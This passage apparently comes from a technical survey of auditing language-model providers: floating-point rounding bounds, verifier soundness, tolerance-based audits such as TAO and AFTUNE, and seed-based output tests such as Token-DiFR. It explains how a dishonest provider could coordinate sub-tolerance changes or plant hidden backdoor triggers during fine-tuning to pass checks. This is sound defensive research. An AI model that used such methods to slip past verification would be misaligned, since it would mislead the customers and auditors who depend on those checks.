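Hardware that truncates breaks the assumption that rounding errors average to zero, and structured inputs can break it too. In an example from Shi, a program multiplies 4,096 ones by 1.005859375 and adds the results. Bfloat16 can't represent that multiplier and rounds it up to 1.0078125, an error of about 0.002. The same error enters the sum 4,096 times, so the total is too large by exactly 8. A bound that treats the 4,096 errors as independent allows a total error of only 1.42, so it would flag the correct program on every run. Someone who controls the inputs or the weights may be able to arrange such repeated errors and get an honest provider flagged.

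*A Refined Probabilistic Error Bound for Sums* notes that for random data whose terms average zero, even the probabilistic bound is too loose by a factor of around √n. For a sum of 4,096 terms, that makes the bound about 64 times too large, which leaves room for a dishonest provider to cheat.

Careful bounds can still work well for single operations. Shi built a tool, numoracle, that tracks shared errors and computes a separate limit for every output number from the actual inputs. Separate limits help because no single tolerance suits all inputs. Correct versions of one normalisation routine, which rescales rows of numbers by their own size, needed a tolerance of 0.00625 on ordinary random inputs but 0.125 on rows close to zero. In the main tests, on 13 GPU routines, numoracle raised no false alarms in 33,960 correct runs on each of two GPUs. On one of the GPUs, it caught 116 of 124 faults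 that Shi planted, while four sets of fixed tolerances caught between 59 and 83.

Those were programming faults that nobody had designed to stay within the limits. Shi also proves a result that matters more for a deliberate attack. If a faulty program produces an output that a correct program could have produced from the same input, any test that accepts every correct output must accept that output too.

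### From one operation to a whole network

A network passes the result of each layer to the next, rounding errors included. Murray bounds the total error after layer l, written Dₗ, by the recurrence

Dₗ = αₗDₗ₋₁ + βₗ.

The term βₗ covers the new rounding errors in layer l. The factor αₗ is the most the layer can magnify an error it receives, which is roughly the most its weights can stretch any list of numbers. If every layer adds an error of up to 0.00024 and can double what it receives, the bound is 0.25 after 10 layers and about 260,000 after 30. Real errors rarely grow this fast, because they would have to point in the most-stretched direction at every layer.

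El arar and colleagues track the error in each number separately and find that cancellation causes much of the error growth. At each layer, their bound multiplies the incoming relative error by a condition number, the sum of the absolute values of the products divided by the absolute value of their sum. If a layer adds 1,000 and −999, the condition number is 1,999, and a relative error of one part in a million in the inputs can grow to 0.2% in the result. The function the layer then applies has its own condition number, which multiplies the error again. Language models also normalise their activations between layers, and *Numerical stability analysis of large language models* (2025) derives separate rounding bounds for that step.

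Measured errors are much smaller than these bounds allow. Yao and colleagues compared three models across GPUs and found that errors did not grow systematically with depth. They call bounds for a whole deep network impractical, so their audit bounds each operation separately. Even these worst-case bounds were 100 to 1,000 times larger than the differences they measured in transformers, the design behind most language models.

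Bounds for a whole network can still be useful if the network is small. Murray's method certifies that no small change to an input would alter a classifier's answer. It requires the margin to exceed the largest change that the altered input could cause plus the largest possible rounding error. On a float32 network that recognises handwritten digits, allowing for rounding reduced the share of certified test images only from 95.74% to 95.50%. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of colour photographs, the share fell from 46.12% to 18.90%, though using measurements from a float64 run of the same network raised it to 32.95%. In float16 the method certified nothing. These networks had 8 to 12 hidden layers of at most 512 neurons, far smaller than a modern language model.

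### The ideal network and the deployed one

Verifiers are programs that prove such properties of networks. Many analyze an ideal network that computes with real numbers and never rounds. Jia and Rinard (2020) warned in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that this overlooks floating-point error, and they found inputs that exposed false results from two verifiers.

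Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give a more general argument. They distinguish the theoretical network, which uses real numbers, from the deployed network, which carries out the same calculation in a particular environment. The environment includes the number format, the hardware, the software and the order of operations. If the order can vary, the deployed network may have several possible outputs for one input. This gives two definitions:

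- A verifier has theoretical soundness if every property it certifies is true of the real-number network.
- It has practical soundness if every property it certifies is true of every output that the deployed network can produce.

They prove that a verifier can have the first without the second, and sums of three numbers are enough to show it. Many verifiers use interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit. After every operation it rounds the lower limit down and the upper limit up, so the exact answer always lies between them. In float32, the next number after 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 is 16,777,218. Take the sum of 1, 1 and 16,777,216:

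- (1 + 1) + 16,777,216 is exactly 16,777,218. Nothing needs rounding, so the lower and upper limits are both 16,777,218.
- (16,777,216 + 1) + 1 is 16,777,216, because each addition of 1 rounds back down.

A verifier that adds in the first order computes the exact answer with no uncertainty, but a machine that adds in the second order returns a number outside the verifier's limits. Szász and colleagues prove that this can happen under any fixed rounding rule if the environment allows every order of addition. The number format can have the same effect. Worked from left to right, the sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0 in float32 and 1 in float64. A verifier that switches to float64 for accuracy therefore gets the wrong answer for a float32 deployment, even though its answer is right for the ideal network.

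Sorting the numbers doesn't reliably find the order of addition that gives the smallest or largest result. When a computer adds 16,777,216 and three copies of 1.25 in float32, starting with the smallest gives 16,777,220. Starting with the largest gives 16,777,222, although one might expect that order to lose the most when the numbers are positive. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order with the smallest or largest result is NP-hard, in which case an efficient method probably doesn't exist. None of the existing verifiers they tested was practically sound.

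Sound bounds are still possible. In the example with two ones, the error is 2 and the worst-case formula gives a bound slightly above 2, so it covers both orders. Murray's later verifier adds a similar rounding allowance, so its guarantees hold for any order of addition, though it certifies fewer images, as described above. But it assumes standard rounding, and the theory does not cover hardware-specific kernels.

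Murray's tests also suggest when the gap matters. He tested three ordinary image classifiers with a verifier that calculates exactly but assumes that the network does too. At the usual limits on how much an image may change, he found no test image for which rounding made the certificate false. He then altered the digit classifier by adding a million to every value in its last hidden layer and subtracting the effect in the next. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel, but in float32 the large numbers made the rounding error about a million times greater. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The verifier certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images, but for 24 of the certified images Murray found a permitted change that altered the float32 answer.

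His own method certified none of the images on the altered network, because its error bound had grown too. A verifier is right to refuse certification in that case. But an auditor who used the same bound as a tolerance would accept larger discrepancies, so whoever chose the weights could give the provider more room to cheat.

Szász and colleagues prove that an auditor who knows the deployed model's number format and order of operations can use the same ones in interval arithmetic to get bounds that contain the deployed result. They expect any verifier with practical soundness to need similarly strong assumptions.

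### Fixed-point arithmetic

Szász and colleagues also point to a way around the problem, citing 2023 work by Lohar and colleagues on networks that use fixed-point arithmetic. A fixed-point number is a whole number of equal steps, such as 1,024ths, so a computer can add such numbers as integers. Integer addition is exact as long as the total fits in the available bits, so the order does not matter. For example, 1, 1 and 16,777,216 add up to 16,777,218 in any order.

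Multiplication still needs rounding, because the product of two numbers with ten binary places has twenty. Rounding to the nearest step adds an error of at most half a step. If a program rounds each of 4,096 products before adding them, the total error is at most 2,048 steps. If it keeps the full products and rounds only the total, the error is at most half a step. Both limits hold on any machine that follows the same rounding rule, and all such machines produce identical results. Systems that prove a computation cryptographically often use integers too.

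However, a fixed step suits only a limited range of sizes. If the step is fine enough for the smallest activations, the largest may overflow. Converting a floating-point model also changes it slightly, so the guarantee applies only if the provider serves the converted model. Storing the weights as integers is not enough if the kernel converts them back to floating point before adding. Cankaya got different results from one run to the next with kernels for integer-quantised weights. Those kernels must have been doing floating-point additions, since integer additions would have given the same total in any order.

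## The case for calibrated tolerances

An auditor can measure honest rounding differences instead of deriving a bound on them. It runs the agreed model on each kind of hardware it accepts, records how far the results differ, and sets the tolerance somewhat above the largest difference. This tolerance can be much tighter than a theoretical bound because real rounding errors mostly cancel. Supporters of this approach also want the auditor to check many points inside the network. A provider can't alter an answer without altering some intermediate numbers, and if each of these has its own narrow limit, the provider may be unable to make a change that matters.

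TAO works this way, and so does AFTUNE, the system from *Trusting What You Cannot See*. Both papers report experiments in which a simulated provider who knew how the audit worked tried to change a model's answers without exceeding the rounding error of an honest run.

### Measuring honest differences

Yao and colleagues ran 50 representative inputs through each model on four types of NVIDIA GPU (A100, H100, RTX 4090 and RTX 6000). For each operation in the model, they compared the outputs from every pair of GPUs, number by number. For each pair of numbers a and b, they recorded the absolute difference, |a − b|, and the relative difference, which is |a − b| divided by the size of one of the two numbers.

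They sorted these differences by size and recorded the value at a series of percentiles, from the 1st up to the largest difference, instead of setting a single limit. At each percentile they took the highest value found on any input and any pair of GPUs and multiplied it by a safety factor of 3. The model's owner commits to the resulting thresholds along with the weights, so nobody can change them during a dispute.

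Suppose an operation outputs 1,000 numbers. Between honest runs, half of the numbers differ by at most 1 millionth, 95% by at most 4 millionths, and all of them by at most 10 millionths. Multiplying by the safety factor of 3 gives limits of 3, 12 and 30 millionths. A provider who shifts all 1,000 numbers by 5 millionths fails the check, because at least half of them must stay within 3 millionths. If the auditor set only the 30-millionths limit, the provider could shift every number by 30 millionths and pass.

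Yao and colleagues checked whether 50 inputs were enough by tracking how their estimates changed as they added inputs. For 90% of operations, leaving out one input changed the estimates by no more than 2%. But this test used medians, and only for the 30th, 50th and 70th percentiles. It is weaker evidence about the largest differences, which depend on rare inputs and which the safety factor has to cover.

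Setting each limit to the highest value measured on any pair of GPUs protects honest providers, but it gives every provider the allowance of the worst pair. If an H100 and an RTX 4090 differ more than two A100s do, a provider on an A100 gets the wider limit even when the auditor also uses an A100. Accepting another kind of chip can widen the limits but never narrow them. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that new devices or software may produce honest results outside the measured thresholds. They suggest approving families of setups and measuring thresholds within each family.

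### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

If the final outputs differ by more than the thresholds allow, the two sides look for the operation responsible:

1. The provider divides the model's operations, in the order in which they run, into several consecutive parts. For each part it posts hashes of the inputs and outputs, with proof that the operations and weights belong to the committed model.
2. The auditor reruns the parts and picks the first one whose output exceeds its thresholds. By doing so it accepts all the earlier parts, and therefore the numbers that enter the part it picked.
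3. The provider divides that part again, and the two sides repeat the process until one operation remains.

The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the model's size. Narrowing a sequence of 4,096 operations down to one takes 12 rounds if each round halves the sequence, and four if each round divides it into eight. When Yao and colleagues tested models with about 1,000 to 5,000 operations, halving took 11 to 13 rounds. The auditor's share of the work was 0.39 to 1.24 times the work of running the model once.

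Once only one operation remains, both sides agree on its inputs, so honest errors from earlier layers can't affect the verdict. If the provider's output lies outside a theoretical rounding bound, the provider loses its deposit. If the output lies inside, a group of independent parties can rerun the operation and vote, using the tighter measured thresholds. The vote is reliable only if most of the voters are honest.

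A provider could exploit this procedure by spreading small changes across operations, so that every operation passes but the final output exceeds the tolerance. The dispute would then end in the provider's favour. Yao and colleagues therefore had to test, above all, whether small permitted changes can add up to a different answer.

### The trial against an informed provider

Under the commitments, the simulated provider could alter only intermediate numbers. It knew the input, the thresholds and the rule for dividing the work in a dispute, but it couldn't influence the voters. In each attempt, it chose a wrong answer and searched for changes that would make the model output that answer while every operation stayed within its limits.

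Yao and colleagues used three models: BERT-large, which sorted short texts into categories; ResNet-152, which classified photographs; and Qwen3-8B, which predicted the next token. For each input, they ranked the wrong answers by how far they trailed the model's own answer, split the ranking into fifths, and drew one target at random from each fifth. They made 1,250 attempts on each model under the measured thresholds, using 250 inputs, and 2,500 under the theoretical bounds, using 500 inputs. The ranges below cover the five groups of targets.

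| Tolerance | BERT-large | ResNet-152 | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured thresholds | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Probabilistic bounds | 0% | 0% | 0.6–2.4% |
| Worst-case bounds | 14.6–58.6% | 0% | 6.4–12.6% |

Under the measured thresholds, none of the provider's attempts succeeded, even when Yao and colleagues made the thresholds two or three times as wide. Under worst-case bounds, 58.6% of attempts on BERT-large succeeded when the target was among the closest fifth. Under the probabilistic bounds, no attempts succeeded on BERT-large or ResNet-152. On Qwen3-8B, up to 2.4% succeeded, and some still did after Yao and colleagues halved the bounds.

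The measured thresholds also raised no false alarms on 1,000 honest inputs. If those inputs are typical, the false-alarm rate is probably below 0.3%. That rate would be acceptable for occasional checks, but false alarms add up over many checks, and the trial is too small to show that TAO suits constant auditing.

### How far the failed attempts got

One successful attempt is enough to prove that a harmful change can pass the audit, but failed attempts show only that the searches used didn't find one. All 1,250 attempts failed, but they weren't independent, because five shared each input. If each of the 250 inputs counts as one attempt, this kind of search probably succeeds less than 1.2% of the time. The limit would be 0.24% if all 1,250 attempts were independent. Neither limit applies to a better search or an easier target.

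The trial drew its wrong answers at random from each fifth of the ranking, but a provider may be satisfied with the runner-up, which is an easier target. On Qwen3-8B, the reported figures imply that the trial's targets started roughly 18 to 26 nats behind the model's own answer. The failed attempts closed about 0.8 nats of that gap at the tightest thresholds, and 2.0 to 2.3 nats at thresholds three times as wide. Many runners-up, however, are much closer than 18 nats.

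A shift of 0.8 nats would be enough to change the leading token at about 5% to 14% of positions, or 50 to 140 tokens in an answer of 1,000, given the density of narrow margins that Cooper and colleagues measured (0.06 to 0.17 per nat). The estimate is crude because it combines different models and assumes that the density for narrow margins also holds for wider ones. The runner-up is also often a word of similar meaning, and its logit may rise and fall with the leader's, which would make it harder to shift one relative to the other. Even so, a success rate of 0% against random targets doesn't rule out a provider being able to change a fair number of tokens in a long answer.

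The attempts had less effect on the other two models. At the tightest thresholds, the failed attempts moved the margin by about 0.3 nats on ResNet-152 and 0.02 on BERT-large, less than 1% of what they needed. An auditor therefore can't assume that a result for one model will hold for another.

A provider could move a margin by 0.8 nats with changes no larger than rounding, whereas switching GPUs in float32 moved it by a median of only 0.00002 nats in Cooper and colleagues' tests. Much of the difference arises because the provider can choose the direction of each change. Suppose an operation outputs 4,096 numbers, each of which can move by a tiny amount e and has an equal effect on the margin. Honest rounding moves some up and some down, so the effects mostly cancel and the margin typically moves by √4,096 × e, or 64e. A provider who chooses every direction so that the effects add up moves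 it by 4,096e, which is 64 times as far.

By the same reasoning, coordinating 3,000 operations would add another factor of √3,000, or about 55, making the combined effect some 3,500 times as large as that of honest rounding. The safety factor and the practice of keeping the highest honest difference allow still larger changes. This is only an illustration, because real operations don't all affect the margin equally, but it shows why a test that measures only the size of a change may miss its effect on the margin.

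Honest errors are uncoordinated, so their failure to grow with depth doesn't show that coordinated changes can't build up, though Yao and colleagues took it as a sign that an attacker has little room. *Seal, Then Sample* cites a 2026 construction by Zamir that settles the general question. The construction turns an ordinary kind of network into one that computes the same function but lets small deviations at each layer steer the final result. Checks on individual layers therefore don't guarantee the whole network's answer, at least when someone untrustworthy may have chosen the weights.

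To rule out every harmful change, an auditor would need an upper limit on how far all the permitted changes together could move the margin. The whole-network bounds described earlier are too loose for this purpose.

TAO proposes that the parties could agree in advance on a rule for choosing between tokens whose logits are almost equal, such as taking the first in a fixed order. Honest runs would then agree more often, and a provider couldn't exploit a near-tie within the range the rule covers. But if the rule applies to tokens within 0.1 nats of the most likely token, rounding determines whether a token 0.1 nats behind counts as tied. The range would also have to be as wide as the shift a provider can cause. With a range of 0.8 nats, the rule would sometimes choose a token less than half as likely as the top token.

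### What changes in bfloat16

Yao and colleagues obtained all of TAO's results in float32 and disabled TF32, a mode in which NVIDIA chips round float32 inputs to 10 bits of mantissa before multiplying. With these settings, honest runs typically differed by a millionth to a hundred-thousandth. These results don't show how much a provider could exploit the tolerance in bfloat16, where it has to be wider.

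AFTUNE's experiments compare the two formats directly. AFTUNE groups a model's layers into blocks. While the model runs, the provider records the activations at the edges of the blocks and sends the customer their hashes. The customer later picks some blocks to audit, and a protected area of a processor on the provider's side reruns them without revealing the weights. The rerun starts from a block's recorded input, and the audit compares its output y′ with the recorded output y by their relative distance:

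‖y′ − y‖ / ‖y‖

Here ‖y‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of the numbers in y. If the recorded output is (3, 4) and the rerun gives (3.003, 4.004), the distance is 0.005/5, or 0.1%.

The tests covered two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, and two image models. Honest errors were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller in float32 than in bfloat16. They also grew with the number of layers in a block, because the rerun had more steps in which to drift from the original.

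A simulated provider then altered the activations at the edges of all the blocks to find the smallest changes that would produce a wrong answer. In some attempts any wrong answer counted, while others required a particular one. In bfloat16, the changes that worked were often no larger than honest error, or only slightly larger, so no tolerance can pass honest providers and still catch every harmful change. In float32, even the smallest successful change was orders of magnitude larger than honest error. Float64 widened the gap further but wasn't necessary for the audit. The paper concludes that auditing a model's answers requires at least float32.

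Precision makes such a difference because an honest provider's rounding error depends on the number format, while the change needed to alter an answer depends mainly on the model and the input. Moving to float32 therefore shrinks the tolerance but leaves the necessary change about the same size.

The bfloat16 finding is more secure than the float32 one. A better search might find a smaller harmful change, which could only strengthen the bfloat16 result. The float32 result calls for more caution, although a gap of several orders of magnitude leaves a wide margin. The inputs also matter, because when two answers are exactly tied, almost any change is enough to decide between them.

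TAO's method has the same problem. *The Blind Spots of Detection* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied TAO's checks in bfloat16 to models shared among five computers, one of them dishonest. The checks accepted about 52% of the altered runs on one model, 4% on another and none on a third.

Rerunning the model in float32 solves this only if the provider also switches from bfloat16, because otherwise the provider's rounding is still in the recorded numbers. In float32, a model with 70 billion parameters needs 280 gigabytes for its weights instead of 140. Yao and colleagues report that TAO slows Qwen3-8B by only 0.3%, but that figure compares two ways of running it in float32, so it excludes any slowdown from giving up bfloat16.

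### Changes to the weights during training

AFTUNE also audits fine-tuning, in which a provider trains an existing model further on a customer's data. The provider records the weights every few steps. The audit repeats some of those steps from the recorded starting point and compares the resulting weights with the provider's.

Bfloat16 was precise enough to detect the weight changes tested in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, which made a model respond wrongly to a hidden trigger or get chosen examples wrong. To work, both kinds of change had to be orders of magnitude larger than an honest provider's rounding error. Each test targeted a single example, which favours the attacker because affecting more examples should take larger changes. Two published methods for planting hidden triggers in language models, applied to four layers of Llama-3.1-8B, also produced deviations that stood out clearly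 in the affected blocks.

One likely reason for the contrast with activations is that a training step changes the weights only slightly. Two honest reruns of a few steps from the same starting point have little chance to diverge, so the tolerance can be tight even in a low-precision number format.

The comparison doesn't rule out a provider spreading a harmful change across many stretches of training. It sets the whole change against the honest error from one short stretch, but a long run has many stretches, each with its own tolerance. If a harmful change is 1,000 times the tolerance, 1,000 stretches provide enough allowance in total. Ordinary training might undo some of the drift along the way, but the experiments don't settle whether it would.

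Attacks on an earlier scheme for auditing training give some reason to worry about tolerances. In proof-of-learning, introduced in 2021, a developer logged a model's weights during training, and an auditor repeated some of the steps and checked that the results matched within a tolerance. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) reported forged logs that passed, and *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) produced forgeries that took less computation and worked across different settings of the audit. Fang and colleagues traced part of the problem to the tolerance. Without a precise model of how hardware noise affects training, nobody could choose a threshold that provably left a forger as little room as possible. AFTUNE fixes more in advance, because the customer supplies the data and the provider commits to the base model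 before any contract exists, but its tolerance for training is still based on measurement.

### Precision, granularity and distance

The two systems seem to agree that an audit in float32 leaves a provider little room, but they measured different things.

| | TAO | AFTUNE |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | float32 | bfloat16, float32 and float64 for answers; bfloat16 for training |
| Points checked | Every operation, if there is a dispute | Edges of the blocks that the customer picks |
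| Measure of difference | Percentiles of absolute and relative differences | One relative distance for a block's whole output |
| Honest runs compared | Four types of GPU | A GPU and the processor that does the audit |
| Result reported | Share of attempts that succeeded within the tolerance | Size of the smallest successful change |

AFTUNE's single distance doesn't show where a difference lies. Suppose a block's output is 10,000 activations, each equal to 1, so that ‖y‖ is 100. Moving every activation by 0.01 gives a distance of 1%. So does changing a single activation from 1 to 2. Honest rounding tends to look like the first case. TAO's percentiles would distinguish the two, because a difference of 1 would far exceed the limit on the largest difference. But the percentiles don't show which numbers changed or in which direction, and a provider can exploit this with coordinated changes.

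When an auditor checks more points, each check covers a shorter computation. Less honest error can build up, so each tolerance can be tighter. But every point also has its own allowance, and a provider can try to use them all together. TAO permits small changes at thousands of operations, while a 32-layer model checked in blocks of four layers has only a handful of block edges.

This may partly explain why the simulated provider in TAO's trial could move Qwen3-8B's margin by 0.8 nats in float32, while AFTUNE's tests in the same format found a gap of several orders of magnitude. AFTUNE also compares against honest error directly, whereas TAO's thresholds start from the highest difference on any pair of GPUs and then add a safety factor. To tell which system leaves a provider less room, someone would have to test both on the same model with the same attacker.

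There is better evidence that checking only the end of the network is not enough. In *TensorCommitments*, Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) compared their own system, which audits selected internal layers, with TOPLOC, which checks only the last layer. Their system detected noise inside the network 12% better and altered prompts 48% better. They also warn against always auditing the same layers, since a provider who knows which ones will be checked can make its changes elsewhere. They recommend choosing the layers partly at random, after the provider has committed to its record.

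Block size also affects how likely an auditor who picks blocks at random is to catch a change. *Trusting What You Cannot See* considers a provider who alters 10% of Llama-3.1-8B's weights, confined to neighbouring layers, at one point in training. An auditor who checks half the blocks has a 50% chance of catching the change if blocks are four layers long, because it fits inside one block, and a 75% chance if they are two layers long, because it spans two. But smaller blocks require the provider to record and hash more data, which slows the model. When the same model was generating answers, recording at the edges of four-layer blocks slowed it by 4%, compared with 14% for single-layer blocks.

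### Whether a provider has the time and the motive

*Trusting What You Cannot See* offers some reassurance to customers who still use bfloat16. A provider who wants to alter an answer has to search for a suitable change while the customer waits. In the paper's tests, Llama-3.1-8B handled a request in about a third of a second. A search requiring as much computation as 300 such requests would take more than a minute and a half on the same hardware, and the customer would probably notice the delay.

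The argument holds for a chat service that replies within seconds. It is much weaker for a job that runs overnight, for a request the provider can predict or has seen before, and for a reasoning model that normally takes several minutes. A provider can also alter only the few answers that are worth the effort, and one slow reply among thousands looks like ordinary congestion. The paper calls the argument "a practical mitigation rather than a security guarantee". An auditor could strengthen it by demanding the commitment within a fixed time after each request, although a provider with more hardware could then search faster.

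TAO relies on a similar argument about money. To deter a provider from running a cheaper model, Yao and colleagues require a penalty S that satisfies

S > (C − C′) / (d − f).

False alarms are unfair to honest providers, and they also weaken the deterrent against cheating. To deter cheating, the penalty must exceed the money saved by cheating divided by the difference between the audit's detection rate and its false-alarm rate. If a smaller model saves $1 per request and the audit catches 5% of cheats without false alarms, the penalty must exceed $20. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it must exceed $25. As the false-alarm rate approaches the detection rate, the necessary penalty grows without limit, because honest providers are punished almost as often as cheating ones.

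Yao and colleagues assume that a provider who alters particular answers would lose money even without a penalty, because finding a successful change would cost far more than the fee for the request. But their formula for the provider's profit includes only the fee and the cost of the work, not anything the provider might gain from the altered answer. A provider that earns one cent for a request and can redirect a $10,000 payment by changing one digit could spend $1,000 on the search, 100,000 times its fee, and still come out $9,000 ahead.

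## Detecting a changed model from its outputs

TAO and AFTUNE both require the provider to record numbers from inside the model. Most customers receive only text, and two incidents in 2025 gave them reason to want a way to test it.

### Uneven vendors and unnoticed bugs

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of its Kimi K2 model, so any vendor can sell access to it. Customers found that the model behaved differently across vendors, especially when calling tools such as a search engine. For its *K2 Vendor Verifier*, Moonshot AI sent 4,000 requests to each vendor and compared the results with those of its own service. A similarity score measured how closely the vendor's model and Moonshot AI's service agreed on when to call a tool. A second score gave the share of calls that followed the required format.

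In the November 2025 tests of the K2 0905 version, one vendor scored 50.6% for similarity and another 69.5%. The share of well-formed calls ranged from 72% to 100%. When Moonshot retested its own service, similarity averaged only 84%, because the model chooses tokens partly at random. The lowest score in these retests was 82.7%, and Moonshot set the pass mark at 80%.

A low score didn't prove that a vendor had changed the model. The open-source serving programs vLLM and SGLang produced well-formed calls only 76% and 73% of the time, and Moonshot AI advised vendors to add software that forces calls into the right format. In a later statement, *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, the company traced many odd benchmark results to misuse of the settings for choosing tokens, but didn't say that vendors were to blame. It also found widespread differences between third-party services and its own.

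The other incident happened on a developer's own servers. According to Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), three bugs made its Claude models worse in August and September 2025. One bug sent 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers at first, and 16% at its worst.

Another bug involved rounding. The model computed token probabilities in bfloat16, but the compiler converted some operations to float32. Parts of the program then identified different tokens as most likely, and the program sometimes excluded the most likely token. Engineers had worked around the problem in December 2024. When they removed the workaround in August 2025, they exposed a deeper bug in a fast, approximate method for finding the most likely tokens. The same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next. Anthropic says its evaluations missed the damage partly because Claude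 often recovers from isolated mistakes.

### Replaying the random choices

An auditor can't tell much from a single token if the provider chose it at random. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues remove most of this uncertainty with a method called Token-DiFR. The provider and the auditor get the same random numbers because they start their random number generators from the same value, called a seed.

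The method relies on a common way of choosing tokens, the Gumbel-max trick. For each possible token i, the program draws a random number gᵢ from a bell-like but lopsided distribution called the Gumbel distribution. It then computes

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ,

where ℓᵢ is the token's logit and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. The program returns the token with the highest z. Over many draws, each token comes up as often as the model's probabilities say it should. Once the seed fixes the noise, only a difference in the logits can change the choice.

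The auditor feeds the provider's text through a trusted copy of the model in one pass, adds the same noise, and finds the token it would have chosen itself. The score for that position is

score = (z of the auditor's token) − (z of the provider's token),

with both values taken from the auditor's computation. Here is an example with invented numbers, for the word after "The meeting is on" at a temperature of 1:

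| Word | Logit | Noise | Sum (z) | Score if the provider returned it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 5.00 | 0.10 | 5.10 | 0.03 |
| Tuesday | 4.60 | 0.53 | 5.13 | 0 |
| Friday | 3.00 | 0.90 | 3.90 | 1.23 |

The auditor would have chosen Tuesday. If rounding on an honest provider's machine raises Monday's logit by 0.02 and lowers Tuesday's by 0.02, Monday wins by 5.12 to 5.11, and the provider gets a score of 0.03. Rounding would have to be far larger to produce Friday. Without the shared seed, the auditor would know only that the model gives the three words probabilities of about 55%, 37% and 7.5%, so Friday would look like an ordinary draw.

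A token that matches the auditor's choice scores zero, whatever model the provider ran. Only the few mismatches provide evidence, so the auditor averages the scores over hundreds or thousands of tokens. If the auditor's settings exclude a token as too unlikely, its score would be infinite. Karvonen and colleagues therefore cap every score so that a handful of tokens can't dominate the average. The auditor compares the average with a threshold set from honest runs on all the setups it accepts.

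### How many tokens the test needs

Karvonen and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B on 2,000 prompts, with answers of up to 512 tokens. The auditor ran each model in bfloat16 on one H200 GPU, using vLLM. Honest providers used either the same setup or one of four others: four H200s, one A100, four A100s, or one H200 with software from Hugging Face.

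The simulated faults were:

- weights stored in 4 bits;
- an 8-bit cache, which compresses the values a model reuses from one token to the next;
- a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0;
- the wrong seed;
- a sampling bug that, for 1% of tokens, ignored the logits and picked at random from the top 2 or the top 32 candidates.

Over 98% of tokens typically matched between an honest provider and the auditor. But many tokens match even when the provider uses the wrong seed, because the models often give one token such a high probability that the sampling noise doesn't change the choice. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, 85% of tokens matched with the wrong seed, and 93% matched when the provider used 4-bit weights.

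The test detected 4-bit weights within 300 tokens, with an AUC above 0.999. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen altered batch of tokens scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Detecting an 8-bit cache usually took between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens.

An auditor who must keep false alarms rare needs more text. Karvonen and colleagues also calculated a version of AUC that considers only thresholds with a false-alarm rate below 1%. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, this measure was 0.977 for 4-bit weights at 300 tokens and 1 at 1,000. For the 8-bit cache it was 0.72 at 1,000 tokens, 0.93 at 3,000 and 1 at 10,000. These figures may overstate the test's accuracy in practice, because each detector was trained to recognise one known fault. An auditor has to choose the cap without knowing what the provider changed, and a good choice can reduce the number of tokens needed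 more than fivefold.

The shared seed also makes the test harder to evade. A simpler test, cross-entropy, measures how unlikely the returned tokens are on average, without using a seed. Quantisation tends to make them slightly less likely, but a provider can compensate by lowering the temperature. For Llama-3.1-8B quantised to 4 bits, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.89 brought the average back to normal. The cross-entropy test then did little better than chance, but Token-DiFR still detected the change.

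### How honest variation hides small changes

A longer sample reduces the luck in an average, but it can't remove a real difference between two honest setups. In a simple model, the tokens are independent and their scores have a standard deviation of σ on every setup. To catch 99% of altered batches with a false-alarm rate of 1%, the auditor needs about

n = (4.65 × σ / gap)²

tokens. The gap is the altered provider's average score minus the average on the noisiest setup that the auditor accepts.

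Suppose σ is 0.1 and an altered provider averages 0.015 (again, invented numbers). If the noisiest honest setup averages 0.010, the auditor needs about 8,700 tokens. If the auditor also accepts a setup that averages 0.013, it needs 54,000. If it accepts one that averages 0.016, the altered provider's average is lower than that of an accepted honest setup, and the auditor can't detect the alteration this way however many tokens it collects.

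Something close to this happened with Qwen3-30B-A3B. The averages below leave out tokens that the auditor's settings would have excluded.

| Provider's setup | Tokens that matched | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| One H200, as used by the auditor | 99.9% | 0.00 |
| Four H200s | 98% | 0.00 |
| Four A100s | 98% | 0.00 |
| One A100 | 97% | 0.02 |
| One H200, Hugging Face software | 95% | 0.06 |
| 8-bit cache | 96% | 0.02 |
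| 4-bit weights | 93% | 0.05 |
| Temperature of 1.1 | 99% | 0.00 |

When the provider and the auditor used the same H200 setup, the test caught every fault within a few thousand tokens. When Karvonen and colleagues also accepted A100s and groups of four GPUs as honest, they could no longer detect the higher temperature or the bug that picked between the top two tokens from the average score. For the temperature change, AUC at low false-alarm rates stayed at about 0.5 as the sample grew from one token to 10,000.

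The 8-bit cache remained detectable, even though its average rounds to 0.02, the same as an honest A100's. One probable reason is that the auditor's settings would have excluded 0.4% of the 8-bit cache's tokens but only 0.1% of the A100's. Even after capping, these tokens raise the batch's score.

The two smaller models varied much less across honest setups. Their averages all rounded to 0.00, and accepting more of these setups barely affected the test. An auditor therefore has to measure honest variation separately for each model. Karvonen and colleagues couldn't say whether the larger model varied more because of its mixture-of-experts design or because of the software that ran it. One possible explanation is that rounding sends tokens to different experts, as in the experiments described earlier.

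### Other ways of combining the scores

A change that is too small to see in the average score may still be visible in individual scores. The bug that picked between the top two tokens affected only 1% of positions, and it still picked the right token at many of those. But the wrong picks sometimes produced much larger scores than rounding usually does.

Karvonen and colleagues therefore tried a second way of combining the same scores. They set every score below the 99.99th percentile to zero and averaged what was left, so that only the most extreme scores counted. With 10,000 tokens, this method perfectly separated the buggy batches from the honest ones in their tests, at a false-alarm rate of 1%, even when the accepted group included A100s.

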